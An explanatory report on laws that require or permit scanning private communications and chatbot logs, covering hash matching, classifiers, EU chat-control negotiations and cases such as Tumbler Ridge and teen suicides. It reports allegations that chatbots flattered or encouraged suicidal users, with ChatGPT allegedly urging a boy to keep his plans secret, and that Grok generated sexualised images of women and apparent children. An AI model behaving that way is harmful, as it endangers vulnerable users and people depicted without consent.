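# How AI Safety Incidents Are Used to Justify Scanning Private Communications

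## What is a scanning mandate, and how does scanning work?

A communications surveillance mandate legally requires a company to examine its users' private communications or report what it learns from them. Governments often propose such mandates after one grave case, such as the abuse of a child, a teenager's suicide, or an attack by someone who had confided in a chatbot. The dispute is over whether a case involving a few people can justify a rule that applies to everyone's private conversations.

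The most developed tools and laws concern child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images, videos or other files that show the sexual abuse of children. Many also cover grooming, in which an adult contacts a child online to sexually abuse them. EU legal texts call grooming "solicitation".

### How a company checks a message

The simplest check is hash matching. A hash is a short code, computed from a file, that identifies the file like a fingerprint. A cryptographic hash changes completely after any change to the file, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when a picture is resized or re-encoded, and some versions also work on cropped pictures. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, a perceptual tool more than 15 years old, is the most widely used tool, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), a review of message scanning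 in the EU.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a paper by fourteen security experts who oppose moving scanning onto users' phones, describes how matching works on a company's servers. The company picks a hash function and gives it to an organisation that may lawfully hold abuse images, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. That organisation runs the function over its collection and sends back a list of fingerprints, or hashes. Whenever a user sends a photo, the server computes its hash and checks the list for the same or a very similar one.

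The company never needs to store the abuse images, which are a crime to possess in many countries. The Commission adds that nobody can rebuild a picture from its hash. That is less certain for perceptual hashes. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) deals with attacks that work backwards from the hash towards the image.

Hash matching detects only material that someone has already found, confirmed and added to a list. It can't detect a new abuse photo, which isn't on a list yet, or a grooming conversation, which has no fingerprint to compare. In *Understanding CSAM detection*, the Tech Coalition, an industry body, says companies add classifiers for this reason.

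A classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether new content belongs to a particular category. Developers train it on a large set of examples, both of the content they want to find and of harmless content, and it then scores each new item. To detect grooming, the software rates a conversation on several characteristics and combines the ratings into one probability. The company decides how high a score must be before an item goes to a human moderator. A classifier's flag is an estimate about content that no person has judged yet, whereas a hash match means that a person has already judged that image, or a near copy of it, to be abuse.

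Four terms help explain how well such a system works. A false positive is harmless content, or a harmless person, that the system wrongly flags. Abelson and colleagues give the example of a list of some 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns, which Europol was using to search text. If everybody's phone were scanned with such a list, it would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists. Precision is the share of flagged items that are what the system was looking for. Recall is the share of all the items sought that the system flags, so a system with low recall misses many of them. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The base rate is how common the thing sought is among everything the system examines. When the base rate is very low, even a tool that seldom errs on any one message can produce mostly false alarms, because it examines so many harmless messages for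 each harmful one.

People who quote such figures sometimes confuse the terms. The European Commission reports an "accuracy rate" for the grooming detector of Yubo, a social app for young people, but the figure is the detector's precision, the share of flagged cases that moderators confirmed. It does not measure how many groomers the detector missed.

Human reviewers then check flagged content, though the law does not require this for every flag. The EU's Interim Regulation is a temporary law that lets companies scan messages for CSAM and grooming. Its first version lapsed in April 2026, and its replacement, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), followed in July. Under the new version, a person must confirm a suspected new image or case of grooming before the company reports it. The law does not require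 this for matches with known images, but Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo have told the Commission that their reviewers audit those matches too.

All five companies send their reports to NCMEC. Police1, a trade publication for police officers, describes it as the central US clearinghouse, which vets material, maintains a large hash database and runs the CyberTipline, the national channel for reports. NCMEC forwards each report to the relevant country's police. A photo that one German sends to another may go from an American company to an American non-profit and then to the German police. Most EU member states that gave the Commission figures said that most or all of their reports come from NCMEC. Not every report becomes a separate case. Swedish authorities point out that several reports can concern the same user and that some describe nothing illegal under Swedish law.

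Meanwhile the company may block the user's account. It may also compute a hash of a newly confirmed image, so that hash matching can find later copies of an image first detected by a classifier. The CSA Regulation, a permanent EU law on child sexual abuse online that the Commission proposed in 2022, would instead send companies' reports to a new EU Centre, which would discard the "manifestly unfounded" ones and pass the rest to national police. The Council of the EU's *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026), a note on the state of the negotiations, also records a provisional agreement that the user should not learn of the report for six months.

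### What end-to-end encryption changes

Hash matching and classifiers both need readable content. With end-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use, only the sender and recipient can read a message, and the service carries scrambled data. A server can still compute a hash of that data, but it won't match any hash on a list. NCMEC blames part of a recent fall in reports on messaging services that adopted this encryption and stopped scanning. EU-related reports from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024.

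Client-side scanning would get round encryption by checking messages on the user's own device, where they are readable before encryption and after decryption. The steps are almost the same as on a server, except that the company sends the hash list to every phone in an ordinary software update. The phone computes the hash of each picture and compares it with the list. A match would probably trigger a second automated check on the company's server, and then perhaps a human review. Some variants warn the user, or tell a parent if the phone belongs to a child, without alerting any authority.

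Apple published the first concrete design in August 2021. Its software would have checked photos on their way to iCloud, its online storage service, using a cryptographic method that compares two lists without revealing entries that do not match. Users could have avoided the check by turning off photo backup. Apple later dropped the plan.

Supporters favour client-side scanning because it leaves the encryption intact. Abelson and colleagues answer that this means little once software has already searched the message, and they regard the result as bulk interception carried out on people's own phones. It also has practical limits, because a phone has less computing power than a data centre and its software cannot compare millions of accounts with one another, as a good spam filter does.

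In the Interim Regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU excluded all communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to cover a photo on the phone that is not yet encrypted, which would rule out client-side scanning. The permanent law may be looser. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on 2 December that Ireland, which chairs the Council's negotiations, had proposed dropping the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning.

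### Why chatbot logs are different

Encryption can keep a messaging company from reading what two people send each other. A company that runs an AI chatbot, however, is a party to the conversation, because its model has to process the readable text in order to answer. Encryption protects the user's words only on their way to the company's servers. The company also usually stores both sides of the conversation, in logs that sometimes cover many months. To leave the company with nothing to read, the model would have to run entirely on the user's own device.

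A government that wants companies to search chatbot logs therefore doesn't need to get around encryption or put software on anyone's phone. The limits on such a search are the law and whatever the company has promised its users.

These tools work less well on what people type to a chatbot, however. Hash matching can detect known abuse images that users upload, but it can't detect messages about suicide or an attack, because no clearinghouse has a list of them. Classifiers and human reviewers would have to find those messages without it and judge what a person intends to do, which is much harder than judging whether a file shows child abuse.

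### From permission to a general order

Laws on scanning range from permitting a company to search communications to requiring it to search everyone's. Since 21 December 2020, EU privacy law has required messaging and webmail services to keep their users' communications confidential, much as it does telephone companies. Until 3 April 2028, the Interim Regulation lifts that duty for companies that choose to look for CSAM or grooming. Searching under such a permission is called voluntary scanning. It is not mandated, since a company that declines to search breaks no rule.

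A law can also pressure companies to scan without ordering them to. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on the CSA Regulation. According to the Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position* (2025), companies would assess the risk that abusers use their service, and any company that found a risk would have to take "all reasonable mitigation measures". Any function for sharing images or videos would count as raising the risk, and the possible measures include voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages. The Coalition, which defends encryption, still welcomed the text because it doesn't order anyone to scan. But a messaging service with photo sharing would start out as risky, and a company that refused to scan might find it hard to show that its other measures were enough. The provisional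 agreement of June 2026 eases this pressure somewhat because it leaves the choice of measures, in principle, to the companies.

A duty to report requires a company to pass on what it has found, but not to look for it. In the United States, companies must report CSAM that they detect to NCMEC. They could choose whether to compare users' uploads with NCMEC's hash list, according to *eliminating child sexual abuse material hash values* by Thorn, a non-profit that builds detection tools. A company under this kind of duty can reduce what it must report by learning less, for instance by encrypting its service. The EU's Interim Regulation permits companies to scan, but those that use it must report every verified suspicion without delay.

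A detection order compels scanning. In the targeted form that the European Parliament favours, a judge could issue one only as a last resort, for a limited time, and on reasonable suspicion that particular users or groups have links to CSAM. According to the Parliament's *How the EU is fighting child sexual abuse online*, such orders would not cover encrypted communications or text messages. The member states' negotiators have accepted the idea of orders aimed at specific users, but want to avoid the word "suspects" so as not to interfere with criminal law.

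A general detection order is addressed to a service and covers its users whether or not anyone suspects them. The European Commission's *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2022) proposed such orders. They could have applied to encrypted services, which could hardly have complied without client-side scanning. The Council removed the orders from its version of the law in November 2025, but asked the Commission to assess, three years after the law takes effect, whether detection should become compulsory.

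Public debate often confuses these rules, and the scanning tools as well. Critics call the CSA Regulation "chat control", and *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community, notes that the name makes many people think of governments ordering apps to scan encrypted messages. The law in force in December 2026 permits scanning but doesn't require it, and it covers only messages without end-to-end encryption. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Separating fact from fiction* objects to treating detection as a single technology, since matching a confirmed abuse image and estimating whether a conversation is grooming are separate tasks.

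The word "voluntary" is also misleading, because the company chooses whether to scan and the people whose messages it scans have no choice. Voluntary scanning can even affect more people than compulsory scanning, since it can cover every unencrypted message on a service, while a targeted order covers only the people it names. This is why the Parliament has resisted a lasting permission for voluntary scanning and pressed for compulsory orders instead. In early December 2026, the negotiators were considering both a lasting permission and orders broader than the Parliament wanted. Konstantin Macher of the German civil liberties group Digitale Gesellschaft told Reuter that adding further measures to mass surveillance was not a compromise.

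## Which incidents are invoked, and how does the argument from them run?

The reasoning from a single grave case to a scanning rule is much the same for an abused child, a suicide and a school shooting. It has five steps:

1. The harm passed through the service, or the person who caused it used the service beforehand.
2. The company held a signal of it, such as an image, a confession or a threat.
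3. Somebody could have told that signal apart, in advance, from similar messages that meant nothing.
4. Somebody who received a warning would have acted on it and changed the outcome.
5. Searching everybody's communications is the least intrusive way to get such warnings.

Politicians seldom state all five. They tell the story, which establishes that somebody suffered and that a company had a record of it, and leave listeners to assume the rest. With a known abuse image, some of those assumptions are safe, because a person has already confirmed what the file shows. A chatbot conversation is only evidence of something that may happen later, somewhere else, so an advocate has to show that the danger was recognisable at the time, that a warning would have helped, and that nothing milder than general scanning would have produced one.

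### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. Tech Justice Law, one of the two organisations that represented his parents, says that he told a character about suicidal thoughts, that no meaningful safeguard took effect, and that the character kept steering the conversation back to suicide. The complaint is that a safeguard was missing, not that somebody at the company received an alert and ignored it.

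The case offers some evidence that a warning would have mattered. His parents knew he was struggling and had hired a therapist, Legal Newsline reported, but his mother, Megan Garcia, says she learned only after his death that he had been talking to several chatbots. A message to her would have told a family already looking for help something it didn't know. The case is much weaker evidence for scanning everyone, because the company could instead have kept children off the product. In late November 2025, Character.AI barred users under 18 from its main open-ended chat, according to K-12 Dive. The family settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on what the company should have detected.

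The second case comes with far more detail about detection. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes their complaint on the company's monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50 per cent and 23 with a score above 90 per cent. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The software also recognised injuries in photographs he uploaded, and ChatGPT's memory held his age. The conversations continued, and the family's law firm, Edelson PC, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that no meaningful intervention followed.

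If those figures are right, there was a signal, but its reliability is harder to tell. According to the same complaint, the last photograph he sent, which showed the means of his death, scored 0 per cent for self-harm risk. The family rightly presents this as a defect, but it also shows how badly a score can mislead when software rates one item without the months of conversation that explain it. The complaint covers one boy who died. Judging how well 23 messages above 90 per cent serve as a warning would require knowing how many users had as many and came to no harm, and only OpenAI could supply that number.

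OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a filing in which the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it. The first point is an awkward defence, because a system that told a boy to seek help that often was evidently classifying his messages as dangerous, and its advice alerted nobody else. The complaint also quotes him as writing that he wanted somebody at home to find out and stop him, and alleges that ChatGPT urged him to keep it secret. A warning to his parents would have done what he said he wanted, which makes this the strongest of the chatbot cases for the claim that somebody would have acted.

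It is a poor case for more searching, though, because OpenAI was already searching. The remedies Hendrix lists from the complaint include age verification and parental controls. The parents' campaign in Washington has also focused on the product. Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Two days later its chairman, Josh Hawley, cited bereaved parents when he demanded chatbot records from five companies, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). A Senate committee later passed a chatbot bill unanimously, and Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* credits the families' testimony.

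### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and herself. Canadian ministers cite this case when they talk of making AI companies report to the police, because OpenAI had flagged her account eight months earlier.

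O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the user's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because they did not identify "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold. She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. OpenAI found it only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

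How the company reached its decision is in dispute. According to a civil claim quoted by Global News, about 12 employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended telling the police, but company leaders refused. Pupils, teachers and others present at the school filed thirty more complaints in September, alleging that the department in charge of public relations, under Chris Lehane, overruled trained threat assessors (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the decision and denied that public relations played a role. None of these claims has come to trial yet. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police, and O'Leary wrote that under its revised rules the company would refer the same account today.

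The police also had information about Van Rootselaar. Officers had visited the home several times over her mental health and had at times taken her into custody for assessment, Global News (2026) reported. About two years before the attack, they seized firearms from the household, then returned them when the lawful owner petitioned for them. However, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force, said it had never previously seized the main weapon or the shotgun used in the attack (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge school shooting suspect was 'hunting,' RCMP says*, 2026). Keeping the confiscated guns would therefore not have taken those two weapons out of her hands. Three days after the attack, the origin of the main weapon was still unknown.

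So Tumbler Ridge offers better evidence than either suicide that people, and not only software, could pick out the dangerous account in advance. The weaker part of the argument is the claim that a referral would have changed the outcome. In June 2025 the police would have received a report of violent chats by a person they already knew, in a household they had once taken guns from. They also knew of her illness and her access to guns, so they were well placed to see what the chats meant. But nobody can now know whether the report would have prompted a new visit, and perhaps a search, or only been filed with the records of the earlier visits.

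The public still knows little of what the reviewers read. The B.C. government (2026) refers to "explicit, flagged threats", while OpenAI says that what it saw fell short of imminent planning. The logs may settle part of this. On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered their release by 8 December over OpenAI's objections, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She let the parties withhold conversations containing tactical advice on explosives and other weapons, so the public may not see the passages most relevant to planning. She also noted in her ruling that the user had described herself as a minor with mental health problems, which matters to the lawsuits over ChatGPT's replies regardless of whether OpenAI should have called the police.

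### Later deaths and attacks

Lawyers and attorneys general have since added many more cases. Before the September complaints, Bond counted more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms. One concerns a Connecticut man who, according to Edelson PC, allegedly killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid delusions for months. Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. Florida also sued the company in June 2026, and eight more states sued in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

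The growing number of cases counters the criticism that lawmakers are reacting to a freak event. Altman has estimated that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before ending their lives. But the lawsuits mostly allege that a chatbot encouraged, advised or flattered a user who was in danger. A company can be at fault for its chatbot's replies whether or not it should have told anyone about the user's messages, so a ruling on the replies would neither strengthen nor weaken the argument for monitoring.

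### Images made with Grok, and the count of AI-generated abuse material

In January 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to "undress" people in photographs. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to two Canadian ministers, refers to millions of sexualised images of women and children made without consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

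Victims, journalists and regulators could find Grok's harmful images without searching private messages, because many users requested them in public posts and Grok replied in public. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation, and French prosecutors raided X's Paris offices. Grok itself made the images, and its owner could have stopped them by changing what it would produce. The case therefore supports a rule about what an AI system may generate, but provides almost no support for one about reading people's messages. Politicians still mention it alongside Tumbler Ridge, as Owen and Hayes do, because both incidents involved decisions by American companies that no Canadian regulator could examine. In their memo, Owen and Hayes warn against treating compulsory reports to the police as the answer.

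Statistics on AI-generated abuse images are cited in this debate as if they were an ongoing incident. They are alarming, and some are easy to misread. NCMEC, the American clearinghouse, counted about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon filed the vast majority of the 2025 reports, after comparing material gathered to train its AI models with fingerprints of known abuse images. The matching files were mostly old photographs and videos copied from elsewhere, and Amazon gave NCMEC no details of their origin that police could follow up. The jump from 67,000 to over a million therefore mainly reflects one company checking its training data. It is not evidence that people made fifteen times as many abuse images with AI, and it has nothing to do with scanning messages.

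The Internet Watch Foundation, whose analysts look at the material they count, gives firmer evidence of growth. It found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Its totals depend on where the analysts look, but looking harder could hardly explain an increase that large. In Germany, *KI treibt Jugendporno-Fallzahlen auf Rekordhöhe* (Patzig, 2026) reported in July that AI was pushing recorded cases of youth pornography to their highest level and that investigators were reaching their limits.

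Hash matching misses newly generated synthetic images, and supporters of scanning see this as a reason to permit or require classifiers. The number of new images also means that any additional report goes to investigators who already have too many.

### The case that ministers and families make

Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI had considered the killer dangerous enough to ban. Within days of learning this, David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that it "looks like" OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the killings, according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). He asked the federal government for a threshold above which every AI company must report. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that Eby called Altman's apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

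A company that goes to the police today risks accusations from users or regulators that it has betrayed users' privacy. Eby argues in paNOW's *Federal officials express 'disappointment' after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026) that a clear legal duty would remove that risk, because the company would be obeying the law. Critics of his proposal tend to overlook this practical argument. The same report quotes Sean Fraser, the justice minister, who wants to know which conversations the police are "currently blind to" and might use to prevent the next attack.

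A ban by itself also protects the company rather than the people a dangerous user may attack. It keeps her off the product, and in this case only until she opened another account. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them. On this view, the families don't need to prove that a referral would have saved their children, only that a private company secretly assessed a threat to the public by its own standard and nobody outside could check its judgement.

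A duty to report would have precedents in Canadian law, which already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions and internet providers to report child pornography that they find on their systems. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks a reporting rule should be considered. If a company has real concerns about people's safety, she says, the police should look into it even when the danger is not imminent. Such a rule would require a company to pass on what it has already found, as most people would probably expect a bartender or a teacher to do. In this limited form, the demand does not include the claim that searching everyone is the least intrusive method.

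Survivors of sexual abuse have a different and in some ways stronger argument. When abuse has been filmed, each new copy injures the victim again, and she usually cannot know who has one. Automatic matching can find copies that no victim could ever report. Omny Miranda Martone, who survived child abuse and was later a target of deepfake pornography, told the Senate about both experiences in *Testimony of Omny Miranda Martone* (Martone, 2025) and said the harms of AI affect millions of families. The copy that matching detects is itself the harm, so a survivor need not predict what anyone will do next. Advocates weaken this case when they claim the same certainty for conversations about suicide or violence.

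### Hindsight, and warnings that nobody used

Anyone who reads Van Rootselaar's messages now knows what she did, but the reviewers in June 2025 did not, and they were choosing among many accounts in which people wrote about violence. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, points out that people use chatbots to get help with crime novels, play out scenes from video games and let off steam. He adds that professional threat assessors judge a person's intent using psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons. An AI company has little information about a user beyond the text of the messages.

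Court cases make it harder to see whether the signal was distinguishable, because a lawsuit needs a victim. The court record omits users who wrote the same things and went on to finish a novel, or who frightened a reviewer and then got better. The bias can also run the other way, since an attack prevented by a quiet referral may never be reported. Settling the question requires the whole set of flagged accounts and what happened to their owners. OpenAI agreed to re-examine its past cases under the new rules, which could in principle provide some of this information and would be more informative than further lawsuits.

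O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account is less of an admission than it seems, because the company had loosened its criteria. On the advice of mental health and policing experts, it no longer required a user to mention a target, a means and a date before reviewers could see an imminent risk. The looser rule catches Van Rootselaar, but it must also catch other people, and the letter includes no estimate of how many. Laidlaw raises the opposite difficulty about a law, saying that if Parliament set a baseline for reporting, "the chances are it's not going to differ very much" from the policy OpenAI already had. A strict legal threshold might have excused the decision that prompted the law, while a loose one would send the police more suspicions than they can handle.

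In several of these cases detection worked and the response failed. OpenAI's software scored Raine's messages, but this led to nothing that kept him safe. Its reviewers read Van Rootselaar's messages and banned her account, but did not alert the police. Police and doctors had already dealt with her repeatedly, and Diab concludes that Tumbler Ridge may hold more lessons for mental health care than for the regulation of AI. That goes a little too far, since the police did not have what she had told ChatGPT, and a further warning can matter most to people who already have grounds for worry. But an incident in which the company found something and did not report it is not evidence that companies scan too little.

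Supporters can reply that a duty to act is useless without continued monitoring. A company that only had to report what it found could reduce its obligations by learning less about its users, so lawmakers would have reason to require monitoring as well. Diab makes a related point about the compromise of sending reports to an independent commission, where trained assessors would filter them before the police saw them. The commission might judge better than OpenAI, but it would still depend on companies continuously scanning and interpreting what users write. Anyone who accepts the limited argument from Tumbler Ridge therefore has to decide whether the law should require every chatbot operator to monitor users as OpenAI does now.

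### Why one event moves lawmakers

Political scientists call such incidents focusing events. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines these as sudden, fairly rare events that harm a particular place or group, or reveal the possibility of greater harm to it, and that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. Birkland compared American hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that such events can push an issue up the agenda quickly, but what follows depends largely on whether organised groups are ready to use them. A disaster gave experts and campaigners an opening if they already had a proposal, but if nobody had one, attention faded with little change.

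Tumbler Ridge fits well, except that the shooting was public at once and its link to ChatGPT was not. *Memo warned PM of public anxiety about mental health, firearms* (Bronskill, 2026) reports that three days after the attack, officials warned Prime Minister Mark Carney of emerging stories about who was to blame. The questions they listed concerned mental health care, access to guns and missed warning signs. On 20 February the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account. *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (CFJC Today, 2026) describes police documents, unsealed in August, which record that investigators read about the June review in that newspaper. Ministers met OpenAI's staff in Ottawa on 24 February. *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings* (Osman, 2026) reports that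 they were threatening legislation by 25 February. By 26 February, O'Leary's letter had promised changes.

The idea of compulsory reports to the police predated the case. Laidlaw recalled that some people suggested such a requirement when Canada was considering online safety legislation in 2021, and that the government dropped it after strong opposition. Owen, who had already recommended bringing AI platforms under Canada's planned online harms law, found ministers newly willing to listen. In Birkland's terms, the shooting gave an opening to existing proposals, neither of which was designed with its facts in mind. Either may still be right, since people also prepare sensible safety rules for years and pass them after a fire. But the speed of a government's response reflects how ready the advocates were and doesn't measure how well the remedy fits.

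The suicides reached lawmakers more slowly. Setzer's death became a public issue only when his mother sued eight months later, and Raine's after four months. Attention came from a legal complaint that quoted the dead boy's own words, and then from a parent's testimony. This may explain why those cases led to demands about the product, which the families' lawyers were attacking, while the shooting led to demands about the police.

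Others used the same shooting to support different positions that fitted their existing views. PolySeSouvient, a Canadian gun-control organisation, complained that the police had blacked out the descriptions of the weapons in the unsealed documents, and said the public needed those details to judge whether gun laws had failed. The Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner urged the government to be less reactive and said that Canadians should not have to give up civil liberties for safety online.

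Opponents of scanning also argue from single cases. The best known involves a San Francisco father, identified only as Mark, whose story the *New York Times* reported in 2022. During the pandemic he photographed his small son's swollen groin so a doctor could examine it remotely. Google's software flagged the picture, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account. The case shows that a classifier can mistake a medical photograph for abuse and that a company may refuse to correct the mistake even after the police clear the user. It doesn't show how often that happens, just as the Tumbler Ridge case doesn't show how often banned users go on to kill.

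## How have child abuse cases shaped the EU's message-scanning law?

European politicians have mostly argued for scanning by citing totals, such as the number of reports or files in a year, and one large police investigation in Germany. Unlike Canadian ministers after Tumbler Ridge, they have seldom based their case on one named victim. Their arguments were enough in 2021 to get companies temporary permission to scan, but since 2022 they haven't been enough to make scanning mandatory, largely because lawyers and privacy regulators raised objections that apply regardless of the number of victims.

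### The gap of December 2020

The dispute began with the EU's 2018 rewrite of its telecoms code, which had nothing to do with child abuse. The new code widened the term "electronic communications service" to include internet messaging and webmail. When that definition took effect on 21 December 2020, those services came under the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law that protects the confidentiality of communications. Until then, providers had searched messages for abuse material under the EU's general data protection law. The directive has no exception for such searches. Member states may legislate for an exception, but not all of them had.

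In July 2020 the Commission published a strategy on child sexual abuse that used a current investigation as an example. Starting from a man in Bergisch Gladbach, near Cologne, German police had found chat groups whose members swapped abuse images and advice on grooming. The authorities spoke of leads to some 30,000 unidentified suspects. The Commission contrasted this with the fewer than a hundred suspects identified so far, and warned that end-to-end encryption made identification harder. It added that reports of online abuse concerning the EU had risen from 23,000 in 2010 to more than 725,000 in 2019.

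The German case is good evidence that abusers organise through messaging apps, but a weaker argument for searching everybody's messages, because the detectives worked from seized devices and followed one member's contacts to the next.

Parliament and the Council did not agree on an exemption in time. Facebook stopped scanning EU users' messages that December, while other companies, including Google and Microsoft, continued. Over the following months, NCMEC recorded a fall of more than half in reports concerning the EU, and the Commission and children's charities used the figure to press for a quick deal. The fall was a better argument than most of the totals in this debate because it showed what happened when the law changed and little else did. It did not measure the harm to children, which depends on what the police would have done with the lost reports.

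Survivors spoke on both sides. The Brave Movement, a survivor-led campaign, later lobbied for compulsory detection. Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner and survivor, opposed even the temporary exemption, because survivors rely on confidential messages to find support and report the crimes against them.

In July 2021 Parliament approved the Interim Regulation by 537 votes to 133. In its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, legislators credited voluntary scanning with a valuable role in rescuing victims. In the next paragraph they called it an interference with the fundamental rights of all users, and added that companies could not justify it merely by having done it before the law changed. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), the text that members adopted when they revived the law, keeps these recitals almost unchanged.

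The recitals also require the least intrusive technology available. Software may scan text only for patterns that point to abuse, and should not be able to deduce the substance of a conversation. Hash matching easily meets that condition because it compares codes. It is much harder to see how a grooming classifier could meet it, because the classifier has to rate what people write to each other.

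Legislators gave the Regulation three years. In 2024, with the permanent law still unfinished, they extended it to 3 April 2026.

### The proposal to compel, and the lawyers' objections

On 11 May 2022 the Commission proposed requiring providers to scan messages, which they had previously only been permitted to do. Its headline figure was 85 million pictures and videos of child sexual abuse reported worldwide in 2021. That figure counts files, including repeats of the same picture, so it is a poor guide to the number of children abused.

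It also gave the more relevant figure that a single company had made up to 95 per cent of the reports received in 2020. If detection is voluntary, a child's chance of rescue depends on which app the abuser uses, and one firm can end most of the detection by changing its policy, as Facebook had just shown.

Under the proposal, a national authority that found a significant risk of abuse on a service could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order. The service would then have to search for known images, new images or grooming, as the order specified, for up to two years for images and one year for grooming. A judge might well have examined each order, but would not have assessed the individual users whose messages the service searched.

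The EU's data protection authorities warned in a joint opinion on 28 July 2022 that the orders could become the basis for general and indiscriminate scanning of practically all electronic communications in the EU. They particularly doubted software that estimates whether content is abusive instead of matching it to known material, because it makes more errors and has to analyse the content itself. They also wanted the grooming provisions removed.

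In an opinion dated 26 April 2023, which soon leaked, the Council's own Legal Service saw a serious risk that the Court of Justice would find that detection orders for messages violate the essence of the right to privacy. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law that limits a right must be necessary and proportionate, and it must respect the essence of that right. Privacy can be weighed against the protection of children when judging whether a limit is necessary and proportionate, but a law that violates the essence of the right is unlawful whatever its benefits. In 2015, in a case about transfers of data to the United States, the Court had held that giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy.

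If that is right, the gravity of the crime is legally irrelevant, and further cases of abuse cannot justify the proposal. The lawyers said the Council could avoid this problem by limiting the orders to people reasonably believed to be connected, at least indirectly, with child sexual abuse offences.

The Commission answered that children have rights under the same Charter, which makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, and that its scanning orders were a last resort, limited in time and subject to independent approval. Supporters also objected to the lawyers' suggestion of searching only people already under suspicion, because this would miss the unsuspected abusers that scanning is meant to find.

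Children's organisations have focused on the technology. The Internet Watch Foundation calls the matching of known images effective, already in use and protective of privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*. This is a fair defence of matching, which reveals nothing about a holiday photo that isn't on the list of known images. But it doesn't answer the data protection authorities' complaint about grooming detection, for which no list exists.

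### Parliament's alternative: orders against particular users

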